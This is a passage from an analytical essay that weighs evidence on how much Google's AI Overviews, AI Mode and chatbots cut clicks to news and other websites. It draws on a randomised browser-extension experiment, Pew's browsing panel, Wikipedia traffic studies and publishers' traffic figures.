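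The AP dispute is the best reply to the claim that readers won't click through to news sites if Google gives them a fuller text, because people could read AP articles on Google News and still went on to other news sites. But an AP article was the same for every reader and contained only what the agency had put in it. An AI Overview can combine the AP's report with the one in the *Detroit News*, and AI Mode can answer the follow-up question that might once have sent someone to the *News*.

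People open Google News to see what is happening, but they usually use a search engine to find something in particular. Athey and colleagues found that Google News had only a small effect on how much news people reached through search. The Spanish results therefore apply more to people browsing for something to read than to someone looking up the pool's closing date.

### What an answer doesn't supply

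In the model of the click, readers who trust a news site keep visiting it if the page offers enough beyond the answer. Google executives accept that sites differ greatly in how much they offer. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Reid said people "want AI and the web" and gave examples of sites that AI can easily replace and sites that it can't. Whether news sites keep their casual readers depends largely on whether those readers want the things that are hard to replace.

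Entertainment is probably the most important of these. Newscron's users were more likely to click through from the extract to the article if the story was about lifestyle, technology, entertainment, culture or sport. The odds of a click were about 70% higher for lifestyle stories than for international news, and about 46% higher for entertainment. Dellarocas and colleagues suggest that people feel personally involved in such stories. With local, international and business news, most people want to know that something has happened and don't need the details.

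Casual readers are as likely as anyone to read for pleasure, and sports sites were among those that lost most when Google News closed in Spain. A good match report is worth reading even if you know the score, but some entertainment news consists of a single fact. A *Father Brown* viewer may need only one sentence to learn that Sorcha Cusack has left.

Casual readers also come across news they weren't looking for. Athey and colleagues found that after the shutdown, Google News users read less breaking news, less "hard" news (anything except sport and celebrities) and less about subjects their usual sites covered poorly. They read almost 70% less breaking news on those subjects. Since nobody searches for a story they have never heard of, AI search seems fairly unlikely to replace this kind of reading.

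The same finding is less encouraging for publishers' own sites. When Google News stopped showing these stories, people did not find most of them on newspapers' home pages instead. They were willing to click on a headline but not to go looking for the news. Whether news sites keep these readers therefore depends heavily on how other services present headlines. Google has added AI features to Discover, its feed of suggested stories, and Wilson-Beales found an especially wide gap there between how often sites appeared and how often people clicked.

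A familiar voice gives people another reason to visit. Reid wrote that people increasingly look for "authentic voices", first-hand accounts and thoughtful analysis. A summary can report a columnist's conclusion, but it is a poor substitute for the column if you enjoy reading that columnist. This probably does more to keep regular readers than casual ones, because someone who looks forward to a particular columnist already reads about that subject regularly. Many of the voices Reid had in mind are also on forums, podcasts and video sites, so news publishers won't necessarily get the visits.

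Pictures attract people to a news site only if they can't see enough of them beforehand. On Newscron, people clicked through to the article 61% of the time when the extract included a picture and 64% when it didn't. The picture seems to have satisfied a few people who would otherwise have opened the article. Video may be harder for a summary to replace, because people have to spend time watching it, and casual readers may well want to see a flood as well as read about it. But a newspaper benefits only if they watch the video on its site.

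The evidence on local detail is mixed. Local news sites benefited from AP articles on Google News, and regional sites in Spain suffered when the service closed there. But on Newscron, people were no more likely to click through to local stories than to international ones. This may be partly because "local news" covers very different things. One line is enough to give the Eastmere pool's closing date, but not to describe the council meeting and name those who voted to close it. A casual reader who lives next door to the pool may want the full account, while most other people in the town just want the date.

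Habit keeps many people visiting news sites, but casual readers by definition lack it. Intermediaries might affect whether they ever acquire it, and the aggregator studies disagree about this. Athey and colleagues found that Google News users viewed about 17% fewer pages by going directly to publishers' sites than matched readers who didn't use the service, and that they returned to direct visits when it closed. Calzada and Gil (2016), in an earlier draft of *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, found that direct visits to Spanish news sites fell by 14% after the closure. They suggest that people discover a newspaper through an aggregator and later go there on their own. If that is right, summaries that keep casual readers from reaching a newspaper could eventually leave it with fewer regular readers as well.

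## Whether summaries reduce visits to websites

The number of visits that Google sends to websites depends on how often people search and how often they click:

total clicks = searches × clicks per search

Publishers mainly complain about fewer clicks per search, while Google's defence relies partly on people searching more. As in the flood example, extra searches can make up for a lower click rate, and this would not show up in a study that measures only clicks per search. Measuring only total clicks could hide a loss that summaries caused, because people may search more for unrelated reasons.

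### An experiment that hid the overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured both numbers in a randomised experiment. They built a Chrome extension that recorded people's searches and clicks and could alter a results page as it loaded.

For *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They wanted people who searched mainly with Google, browsed only in Chrome and used their computers for more than paid surveys. Of the 3,710 who began the screening, 1,065 qualified and installed the extension, fewer than the 1,500 or so the researchers had planned for. The researchers removed 19 people who rate search results for Google, because they don't search like ordinary users.

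The extension then assigned each person at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension deleted each one and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people got AI Mode instead of the usual results page, whatever they searched for.

More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that, according to Sen, only one participant guessed the study was about AI Overviews. It is therefore unlikely that people clicked more because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

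Even when the extension hid an overview, it recorded that Google had produced one. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kinds of search with and without the summary. PPC Land reports these results from the June 2026 revision of the paper:

| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
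| Zero-click searches | 73% | 54% |

The overviews reduced clicks on links other than advertisements by 39.8%. People clicked on advertisements about equally often in both groups. The 39.8% figure includes clicks on links inside the overviews. According to Radsch, those links accounted for only about 7% of the clicks to websites from these searches, which works out to roughly one click for every 40 overviews.

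Google produced an overview for 41% of the 68,089 searches. The rest served as a placebo test, because they had no overview for the extension to hide. If people in the second group tended to click more anyway, or if the extension itself changed their behaviour, they would have clicked more on these searches too. In the April version of the paper, the second group clicked 0.66 times per search on these searches and the first group 0.63 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

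### Did people search more?

People who saw overviews averaged 98 searches in the two weeks, and people who didn't averaged 93. This difference could easily be due to chance. The revised version of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) also reports no effect on search frequency.

However, the April figures have a margin of error of about 17 searches either way, so overviews could have increased searching moderately without the experiment detecting it. Total clicks per person is more informative because it includes clicks from any extra searches. Among the 713 people who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw overviews clicked through to websites about 51 times, and those who didn't clicked about 60 times. Nearly all of the difference came from searches with an overview, where it was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

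These two totals are estimates of V(a) and V₀, the visits per reader with and without summaries, although they cover all websites and not just news. Since V(a) is lower than V₀, summaries are substitutes for websites. The loss is about 15% of all visits from Google searches. It is much smaller than 40% because most searches had no overview.

Google could still be right that its total clicks to websites have been "relatively stable". If overviews reduced clicks to websites by 15% but searches grew by about 17% for other reasons, the total would barely change. Websites would still have received more visits without the overviews.

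### Which searches lost clicks

According to the revised paper, Google placed more than 87% of the overviews at the top of the page, and these caused practically all of the loss. In the April version, people clicked 0.32 times per search when an overview appeared at the top and 0.60 times when the extension hid it. When Google placed the overview lower, hiding it made no difference. The first ordinary result was affected most. Hiding an overview above it nearly doubled its clicks, from 0.12 to 0.23 per search.

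Agarwal and Sen did not randomise where the overviews appeared, so they can't tell whether websites would recover their visits if Google moved the overviews down. Google chose each position, and it may put overviews lower when people are likely to want something else. Differences in visits could therefore reflect the type of search as well as the overview's position.

About 71% of the searches were informational, meaning the person wanted to find something out. Hiding the overview on these searches added 0.26 clicks per search. Hiding it had no clear effect when people wanted to reach a particular site or buy something, but these groups were smaller and the estimates less certain.

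Neither version of the paper reports separate results for news sites or news searches. Sen told Seufert in an interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that a thousand people observed for a few weeks are too few to reveal effects in small parts of the sample. The average result may apply fairly well to someone who asks when the Eastmere pool will close, since that is an informational search. It may apply less well to someone who searches for news of a flood and wants photographs, interviews and the latest developments. The 40% figure describes websites in general, so applying it to news means assuming that the effect is the same for news searches as for other searches.

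Agarwal and Sen's experiment also covered only desktop computers. Radsch, who wants regulators to act against Google, suggests that the losses would be worse on phones, which is plausible because an overview takes up more of a small screen.

### How long the effect might last

After the main two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the first two groups. About 60% of participants had kept the extension, and people again clicked more when it hid the overviews. Sen told Seufert that the change in behaviour sets in quickly.

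A few weeks is too short a time to show what happens as habits change. Sen thinks websites could recover some visits if people learn to scroll past overviews, as many do with advertisements, or lose more if people move to AI Mode, where they click less.

The experiment is also a poor guide to what would happen if Google removed AI Overviews for everyone. The participants didn't know that anything was missing, so they had no reason to go elsewhere. If everyone lost the summaries, some people might ask ChatGPT instead, and news sites would not get those visits back. People at Google told Seufert that they had little choice but to change search because ChatGPT threatened their business.

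### Were the lost visits worth having?

Google usually responds to figures like these by saying that the lost visits had little value, because most were what Reid calls "bounce" clicks.

This claim can be tested by measuring how long visits last. In a made-up example, people click 62 times without overviews and leave almost immediately after 30 of those clicks. If overviews removed 25 of the quick visits and nothing else, 37 visits would remain, five of them quick. The share of quick visits would fall from 48% to 14%, and the average visit would be much longer.

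PPC Land describes three measures that Agarwal and Sen used to look for such a change:

- how often people used the back button to return to the search results;
- how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else on the page;
- how long they spent on the page.

None of the three differed meaningfully between people who saw overviews and people who didn't. Overviews seem to have reduced quick and longer visits by about the same proportion.

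The first measure is close to Reid's test of a "quality click". But her figures compared one year with the next, so they could be right even if overviews didn't cause the improvement. For example, visitors might have stayed longer because Google ranked pages better.

Sen acknowledged to Seufert that Google may be measuring something else. The extension could not show whether people bought anything after clicking. The experiment also recorded too few clicks on links inside overviews to judge those visitors separately. Google may mean these visitors when it speaks of better clicks. They could be unusually interested without affecting the average much, since they make only about one click in 14.

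The experiment suggests that overviews take away both brief visits and visits from people who would have stayed longer. Even an eight-second look at the pool story is a news visit, and losing only visits like that would affect casual reading almost exclusively. The longer visits are more useful to a newspaper that hopes to sell subscriptions.

### What happened in AI Mode

People whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked even less, making 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.53 for people who saw Google as usual. These averages include every search, whether or not it would have produced an overview.

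The true difference may be larger, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation, including any follow-up questions, as one search. A person who asked four questions in a conversation and clicked once would have a rate of one click per search, while a person who made four ordinary searches and clicked once would have a rate of 0.25.

But many people in this group uninstalled the extension or got around it, some by installing other software that made Google show a plain list of links. People who wanted links had the most reason to leave, so those who stayed were probably less inclined to click in the first place. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the result as exploratory.

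The participants also disliked AI Mode. People who saw the usual page rated their satisfaction with Google Search at about 4 out of 5, and those with AI Mode rated theirs 1.14 points lower. They also rated the quality of the information 1.15 points lower and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. The ratings might have been even worse if everyone had stayed, since many of the unhappiest people had presumably left.

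The extension used AI Mode for every search, even when someone only wanted to open a familiar website such as their bank's, which is awkward to do through a conversation. The results therefore don't mean that people who choose AI Mode dislike it. They do suggest that people resist an AI answer when it gets in the way of something else they want, which could limit how far such answers replace websites. Even among those who stayed, about 30% of searches led to a website, according to the April version.

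### Pew's record of ordinary browsing

An earlier study, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, followed a more representative group but did not change what they saw. It analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants belonged to a panel recruited by post from a broad sample of home addresses, and had agreed to install software that tracked the pages they visited.

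The software recorded web addresses, so Pew knew what people had searched for but not what Google had shown them. In April, Pew reran the 68,879 searches and noted which ones produced a summary. It then looked at the page each person had visited right after each search in March, and counted it as a click if its address matched a link in the results.

People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search results pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

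The 8% click rate with summaries leaves out clicks on the sources they cite. Including those clicks raises the rate to 9%, which is 40% below the 15% rate without summaries. Many people compare 8% with 15% instead, which makes it look as if summaries nearly halved clicking. The 40% drop is close to the experiment's result, though rounding alone could move it by several points.

The two click rates in Pew's comparison would differ even if summaries had no effect, because the searches that produce summaries are different from those that don't. Google is more likely to show a summary for a long question than for a search of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a newspaper will probably click through to it, while someone who asks how many days there are until Easter may not have clicked on anything even before summaries existed.

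Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Their statistical model accounted for the length of the search, whether it was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and the fact that some people click more than others. Summaries were still associated with fewer clicks. For the simplest searches, the odds of a click were roughly half as high with a summary, and the gap was smaller for longer searches.

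The model can't fully account for differences between searches, since two searches of the same length may have quite different purposes. Chapekis and colleagues say that their data cannot establish cause and effect.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment can help estimate how misleading a comparison like Pew's might be. In the April version, people who saw Google as usual clicked 0.38 times per search with an overview and 0.63 times per search without one. From these two figures alone, a researcher would conclude that overviews reduce clicks by 40%, close to the 38% found by the randomised comparison in the same version. The difference between searches that produce overviews and those that don't hardly mattered in that group. This makes Pew's result more credible, although its panel and its method of counting clicks were different.

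### Google's objections

Google rejected Pew's findings. According to Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, the company said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". It also said it had seen no significant drop in total traffic to websites. In the statement, Google did not explain how the searches were skewed or give a click rate from its own records.

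In the same article, Duane Forrester, who used to work for the search engine Bing, objected that Pew's searches were a tiny fraction of the nearly 500 billion that people make on Google each month. This objection is weak, because a survey's precision depends mainly on the size of its sample and hardly at all on the fraction of the population it covers. A better objection would be that the searches came from only 647 people, and that many of their searches must have resembled one another.

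The delay between March and April is a more serious problem. Google may show a summary one day and not the next, so Pew must have put some searches in the wrong group. If these mistakes were random, they would have made the two groups more alike, so the true difference would be larger than the one Pew found.

The mistakes might not have been random for news. For example, someone might have searched for news of a storm on the day it struck, seen no summary and clicked on a newspaper's report. If Google produced a summary for the same search in April, once the facts had settled, Pew would have wrongly recorded a click on a page with a summary. Such mistakes would also make summaries look less harmful to websites than they were.

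Aaron Smith of Pew defended the findings to the BBC by saying they agreed with studies by web analytics firms, according to Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*. This agreement is only modest support, because those studies also usually compare different searches or different periods. Reid made a similar complaint about outside studies in general, arguing that some blamed AI for declines that began before Google introduced it.

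Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids most of these problems because it recorded what was on the page at the time of each search and compared people over the same weeks. Google could still object that paid volunteers on desktop computers are not typical users, but to dismiss the result, it would have to show that other people react to overviews very differently.

### Why Wikipedia lost only about 5%

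Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a much smaller loss at English Wikipedia in the October 2026 version of their paper. Monthly search visits fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition and by 4.82% relative to the French one. Each comparison covers about half a million articles. The researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost 100 million search visits a month.

These percentages include many visits that overviews could not have affected. The researchers measured the effect of Google's launch in the United States in May 2024, but people worldwide read English Wikipedia, and most of their searches did not produce an overview. Suppose that 40% of the visits came from the United States and that 30% of those came from searches that now had an overview. Overviews could then have affected only 12% of visits. If they removed 40% of those, the total loss would be 4.8%. A 5% drop in all search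 visits can therefore be consistent with a 40% drop in visits from searches that show a summary.

The study also counts only visits that come straight from a search engine. Someone who arrives at one Wikipedia article often follows links to others, so the site may have lost more page views than the figures show.

Other researchers, including Xu and colleagues in May 2026, have cited the same study for a loss of about 15%. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study, which used different data. The earlier version counted all page views, not just those from search engines, and compared English Wikipedia with the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese editions.

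The earlier version also compared numbers of views where the later one compares percentages. This can make a large difference, because English articles have far more readers:

| Average daily views per article | Before | After | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −17% |
| Other four languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −14% |

Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves a loss of 221 views, which is 15% of the original 1,458. But the other editions lost almost as large a percentage of their readers as the English one. If English readership had fallen by the same percentage as theirs, it would have ended up only about 4% higher than it did.

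The newer estimate is also uncertain. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English search visits with Japanese ones, they found a decline of 16.5%. They give this result less weight because the Japanese edition has a different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period. The German and French results also depend on the editions following similar trends. The German result would no longer be clearly different from zero if the editions had diverged after the launch by about 40% as much as they did in their most divergent month before it. For the French result, the threshold is 35%.

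Wikipedia is one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most often, but in the study, those citations don't seem to have made up for the visits it lost.

### Comparing the sizes

The results look less contradictory alongside the visits that each one counts:

| Study | What it counts | Difference with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks from searches that have an overview | −40% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks from all Google searches | About −15% |
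| Pew Research Center | Share of results pages that led to a click | About −40% |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | Search visits to English Wikipedia from anywhere | About −5% |

The 40% figures are the best guide to what happens when a reader sees a summary. The other figures also depend on how often readers see one, so they will increase if Google shows summaries on more searches, even if readers react to summaries the same way as before.

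The studies disagree about how often people click. Without a summary, 46% of searches in the experiment led to a website, compared with 15% of the visits that Pew recorded. This is probably partly because Pew looked only at the next page and counted each return to the results as a separate visit. The experiment's participants were also active computer users, whereas Pew's panel was chosen to resemble the adult population. The proportional loss is therefore easier to compare than the number of clicks.

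None of the results shows summaries coming close to replacing websites completely. In the experiment, 27 of every 100 searches still led to a website when the overview appeared, compared with 46 when the extension hid it. The results also provide little evidence about news in particular. Pew found that only 5% of the summaries linked to news sites, about the same as for ordinary results, so most of the clicks in these studies went to other kinds of website.

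### Equally satisfied with or without summaries

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw no overviews were just as happy with Google as people who saw them. Both groups gave it about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, for the quality of the information and for how easy it was to find.

This suggests that summaries and websites were close substitutes for many of the participants' searches. People read the summary when there was one and often stopped there, but they were equally content when they had to open a website instead. Agarwal told Seufert that the summary's position may explain this, because people give their attention to whatever is at the top of the page.

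If he is right, many lost visits do not reflect a strong preference for AI answers. In the model of the click, a visit is barely worth the effort to these readers, so a small convenience is enough to keep them on the results page. But a small increase in perceived accuracy could have the same effect, so equal satisfaction can't show whether the error argument or the convenience argument is correct.

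The survey asked people about their experience after two weeks, and Agarwal accepted that they might have forgotten a slight improvement in convenience. The poor ratings for AI Mode show that the questions could detect a large difference, but they may have missed a small one. Summaries might also have saved people time but given them less detail, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

Equal satisfaction also does not mean that people were equally well informed, because the participants rated the quality of the information but nobody checked whether it was true. Someone who reads the wrong closing date for the Eastmere pool, for example, will be satisfied with the answer until they arrive and find the pool closed.

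None of these studies varied the accuracy of the summaries. Agarwal and Sen showed or hid Google's summaries, while the other researchers observed what happened as those summaries appeared. The results therefore show the effect of having a summary at all, but not how many visits would remain if every summary were correct.

The experiment's one hint comes from participants' trust in AI-generated information, which they rated beforehand. In the April version, hiding overviews added 0.27 clicks per search among people with high trust and 0.19 among the others. This difference is in the direction the error argument implies, since people who trust summaries have less reason to check them, but it could be due to chance. The difference between people who were comfortable using AI tools and those who weren't was larger, at 0.28 against 0.15, and less likely to be due to chance. That fits the convenience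 argument better, although people who are comfortable with AI may also differ in other ways.

Changes over time also can't isolate the effect of accuracy. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, linked AI Overviews to 34.5% fewer clicks on top-ranking pages in April 2025 and 58% fewer in February 2026. Summaries may have become more accurate between those dates, but Google also showed them on more searches, and people had more time to get used to them. Any of these changes could have increased the loss of clicks.

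## How much casual news reading AI summaries reach

An AI summary can replace a visit to a news site only if the reader sees the summary. Agarwal and Sen measured what people do when an overview appears above the links, but much casual news reading doesn't involve a search results page, and many results pages about the news have no overview.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of casual reading begins with a question that a summary could answer. The closest evidence is the Digital News Report 2026, a survey of about 100,000 people in 48 markets. Amy Ross Arguedas, one of its authors, discusses it in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). Each week 54% of people get news from social media and video platforms, 51% from news sites and apps, and 10% from AI chatbots. These figures overlap because many people use more than one of these sources.

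These figures also count people rather than stories. Someone who reads forty articles on a newspaper's site and asks ChatGPT one question about an election counts once for each source, so the 10% overstates the importance of chatbots. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news.

Search summaries have little to do with the most popular route to news. Someone who scrolls past a video of a flood will see a summary only if they then search for more. Of the 51% who use news sites and apps, only those who come from a search engine could have seen a summary on the way.

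### Who asks a chatbot about the news

The share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but Ross Arguedas's account suggests that few of these new users are casual readers abandoning news sites. Interest in news is a very strong predictor of using a chatbot for it. She thinks this is because people have to open the chatbot and type something in, which those with little interest in news seldom bother to do. People on the far left and far right use chatbots for news more than people in the centre, which she also attributes to their greater interest in news.

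This fits poorly with the idea that AI answers appeal mainly to people who follow the news lightly. It also suggests that chatbots mostly add to other sources. About four in ten people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets where survey respondents were asked. A follow-up question is about a story the person has already seen, so the reading began somewhere else. Around a third ask for the latest news, which is closer to what a casual reader might do instead of visiting a news site.

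The youngest age group uses chatbots for news the most, but publishers already find young people hard to reach. Some of these chatbot users may never have had a habit of visiting news sites to give up.

The survey's chatbot figures leave out the summaries in Google Search, which also reach people with little interest in news. So for casual readers, the number of chatbot users matters less than how often Google shows a summary for news searches.

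### How often Google shows an overview

Estimates of how often searches produce AI overviews differ widely. Pew found them on 18% of the searches its panel made in March 2025, and Agarwal and Sen found them on about 41% in early 2026. A few months later, Xu and colleagues found them on only 13.7% of queries.

Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software collected the queries trending in the United States in 19 subject categories from Google Trends, Google's public record of popular searches. It typed each query into Google letter by letter, with irregular pauses to look less like a machine, and checked the results page for the AI Overview icon. Each search used a fresh browser with no history, so earlier searches could not influence the page. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 produced an overview.

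Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. Xu and colleagues counted a query as a question if it began with one of 15 words, such as "who", "how" or "did". The rate was 84% for questions that began with "how" and 48% for those that began with "who". Two-word queries, many of which are presumably names, had a rate of 3.4%. An overview will therefore probably appear for "when does the Eastmere pool close" but not for "Eastmere pool".

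Only 7.6% of the trending queries were questions, which explains much of the low average. If 57% had been questions, the same two rates would have produced an average of 41%, as in the experiment. Agarwal and Sen's participants may have asked far fewer questions than that, because longer queries produce more overviews even when they aren't questions. But the calculation shows that Google could treat each kind of query the same way in both studies and still produce very different averages.

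Pew found a similar pattern, with summaries on 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those of ten words or more, according to *AI Overviews en France* (2026), a report by the French trade magazine mind Media. Timing probably also explains part of the gap between Pew's 18% and the experiment's 41%, since Google expanded AI Overviews in the ten months between the two studies.

The rate differs in other samples. The search analytics firm Sistrix, cited by mind Media, found overviews on more than 20% of 100 million searches in Germany. *AI Overviews just launched in France* (Deda, 2026) reports a rate of 52.6% for 100,000 French keywords in 20 commercial and other niches, less than a month after the launch there. Deda works for SE Ranking, which sells tools to search marketers. The keyword list also doesn't reflect how often people search for each phrase, so one that ten people type in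 a month can count as much as one that a million people type. The trending queries have the same limitation, because Xu and colleagues weighted them all equally.

| Source | What was counted | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | Searches by American adults, March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches by American desktop users, early 2026 | About 41% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending American queries, spring 2026 | 13.7% |
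| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries in the form of a question | 64.7% |
| Deda | French keywords, August 2026 | 52.6% |

### Searches about the news

Of these samples, the trending queries come closest to news because they follow events. More than half were about sport, where the rate was 9.8%. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 9.6% for law and government, compared with 26.6% for health, 39.9% for science and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure.

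Google says it is cautious about sensitive subjects, and Xu and colleagues attribute the low political rates to that caution. They point out that Google doesn't apply it evenly, since health is sensitive too. But the way people phrase their queries may explain part of the difference. The rates by subject aren't adjusted for phrasing, and people often look up politicians by name. If most political queries were two or three words long, they would have produced few overviews even if Google had treated politics like any other subject.

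Google does show overviews for some big events. They appeared for 32.1% of trending queries on 2 April 2026, when the Artemis II mission took off, and for 22.3% on 16 March, just after the Oscars. Journalists had written about both events for weeks beforehand, so summaries could draw on plenty of settled material, which doesn't exist in the first hour after an earthquake.

The Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* has measured how often Google's AI overviews appear in the searches that bring it readers. Google launched overviews in Switzerland in March 2025. The paper's staff sampled the queries that brought it the most traffic, sorted them into three groups and used a monitoring tool to see which produced an overview. Bérengère Farcot, who runs marketing and audience there, gave the results to mind Media. About 13.5% of news queries had an overview, and that share had not changed in a year. For practical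 information and other articles that don't date, the share had risen from 14% to 17%. Overviews almost never appeared when people searched for the newspaper by name.

The 13.5% is close to the 13.7% for trending queries, but the two methods differ so much that the match may be a coincidence. The lack of growth is more informative, because it means Google can show more overviews every year without showing more of them on news.

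Farcot also compared click rates on the same news queries before and after overviews appeared. They fell from 7.2% to 4.3%, a 40% drop, the same as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. That experiment had no separate result for news, so Farcot's comparison is useful evidence that news searches lose clicks at about the usual rate. But because it only compares click rates over time, it can't rule out other causes, such as the paper's articles slipping down the rankings for those queries.

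A trigger rate near 14% therefore seems a better estimate for news searches than 41%, though it may still be too low for casual readers. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who know little about a subject are more likely to type a full question, and so to get an overview. For example, a regular reader who wants the latest on a strike might type the union's name, while someone who hasn't been following it might type "why are the trains not running".

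### What publishers have lost

Publishers' own figures look far worse than these rates suggest. Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, found that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States (Tobitt, 2026, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*).

Part of the 33% fall in search visits between November 2024 and November 2025 is probably a return to normal after an unusually busy month for news, when Americans elected a president. Tobitt also reports that search visits in November 2025 were 21% below their level in May 2023. Together, the two figures imply that visits were about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. The same calculation gives 26% for the United States, and a larger rise makes sense in the country that held the election.

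*Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline. The election can't explain this drop. A site that lost 20% of its search traffic in one year and 40% in the next would keep 48% of the original amount.

Small sites have lost a larger share of their Google Search traffic than large ones. In another Chartbeat analysis, which mind Media describes, sites with between 1,000 and 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of that traffic between March 2024 and March 2026, while those with more than 100,000 lost 22%. Casual readers seem to be disappearing fastest from the sites they are least likely to visit by habit, although small sites may also depend more on the kind of practical articles Google summarises.

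A British study commissioned by the Association of Online Publishers separates these kinds of article. It covers 10.8 billion page views on 147 websites belonging to eight large publishing groups. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports that visits from Google Search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. News publishers lost about 5% of these visits, and publishers of consumer and trade titles lost 18%.

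The results by subject and type of article are more telling:

| Visits from Google Search, first to second quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| News | +2% |
| Politics | −7% |
| Finance and business | −23% |
| Technology | −28% |
| Ordinary reporting | −4% |
| Opinion and commentary | +4% |
| Guides and how-to articles | More than −20% |

News publishers lost visits even though visits in the study's "news" category rose slightly, so much of their loss must have come from other things they publish. A newspaper loses money when fewer people read its guide to cleaning an oven, but that doesn't mean they have stopped following the news. Politics is an exception, which is puzzling because Google appears to show few overviews on political searches.

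Reeves calculates that visits from Google will halve by the third quarter of 2027 if they keep falling by 7.1% a quarter. The arithmetic is right, but one change from winter to spring is a poor basis for a forecast. Visits to sports articles rose by 37% over the same three months, which probably had more to do with the sporting calendar than with AI.

### Newspapers that report no loss

Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026. About seven weeks later, Louis Dreyfus, who runs the Le Monde group, said its audience had not dropped suddenly. Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far* contrasts his remarks with a complaint from APIG, an alliance of French newspapers that includes *Le Monde*. The alliance had cited an estimate by the regulator Arcom that overviews reduced sites' traffic by between 33% and 38% in other European markets.

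Dreyfus replied that the estimate refers only to visits from Google Search. Search engines provide about half of the visits to major news sites, he said, so a 30% loss of search traffic would be a much smaller loss overall. *Le Monde* is also less exposed than most, because 36% of its traffic in August came from its apps. Its English edition, whose readers are mostly in countries that already had overviews, grew by 7% in the first half of 2026.

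*Le Monde* may still have lost search visits. Dreyfus gave no separate figures for search, and seven weeks is a short period, and an unusual one when it includes August, when much of France is on holiday. But APIG said that early reports showed no massive impact. That is stronger evidence than a similar remark from Google would be, because the alliance was complaining to the competition authority at the time.

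*Le Temps*, which has a longer record, stayed at about 15 million page views a month for more than a year after overviews arrived, even as clicks on affected news searches fell by 40%. Farcot credits the steady traffic partly to growth in visits from Google's Discover feed. Nearly 70% of the paper's traffic comes from Google, mostly from Discover, so search can't bring in more than about 35%. If overviews appear on 13.5% of searches and remove 40% of the clicks from those searches, *Le Temps* loses less than 2% of its traffic, a loss a newspaper could easily fail to notice.

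### Other reasons for the decline

Publishers' traffic from other companies has also fallen. Between May 2023 and November 2025, visits from all outside sources fell by 24%, slightly more than visits from Google Search did, according to Tobitt. Visits from Facebook fell by 43% and from X by 46%. Overviews can't have caused the losses from Facebook and X, and some of the causes, such as a general decline of interest in the news, may also have reduced searches.

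Google also changes how it ranks pages, and a site that drops from the top of the results to fifth place will lose clicks with or without a summary above it. APIG's head of digital development said Google's anti-spam update in August 2026 would make early French figures harder to interpret. PPC Land blames a broader update in December 2025 for news sites' heavy losses of Discover traffic.

Chatbots could also take visits away from publishers. Some people may ask ChatGPT about a story they would once have looked up on Google, and chatbots send very few of them on to publishers. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT supplied only 0.02% of the outside visits that Chartbeat recorded. But this can't be the main explanation for the American losses, because chatbot use for news has barely grown in the United States over the past year, and search traffic there was already falling faster than in the rest of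 the world.

Some reports make the decline look larger by confusing shares with amounts. PPC Land bases its claim that news publishers have lost half their Google Search traffic in two years on a fall in web search from 51% to 27% of their referrals. That share could fall without any loss of search visits if other referrals grew enough. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) makes this point about Chartbeat's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Direct traffic can also change search's share, and *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct traffic has been growing.

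### How many visits overviews can take away

The share of a site's visits that overviews remove is roughly

share of visits from search × trigger rate × share of clicks lost when an overview appears

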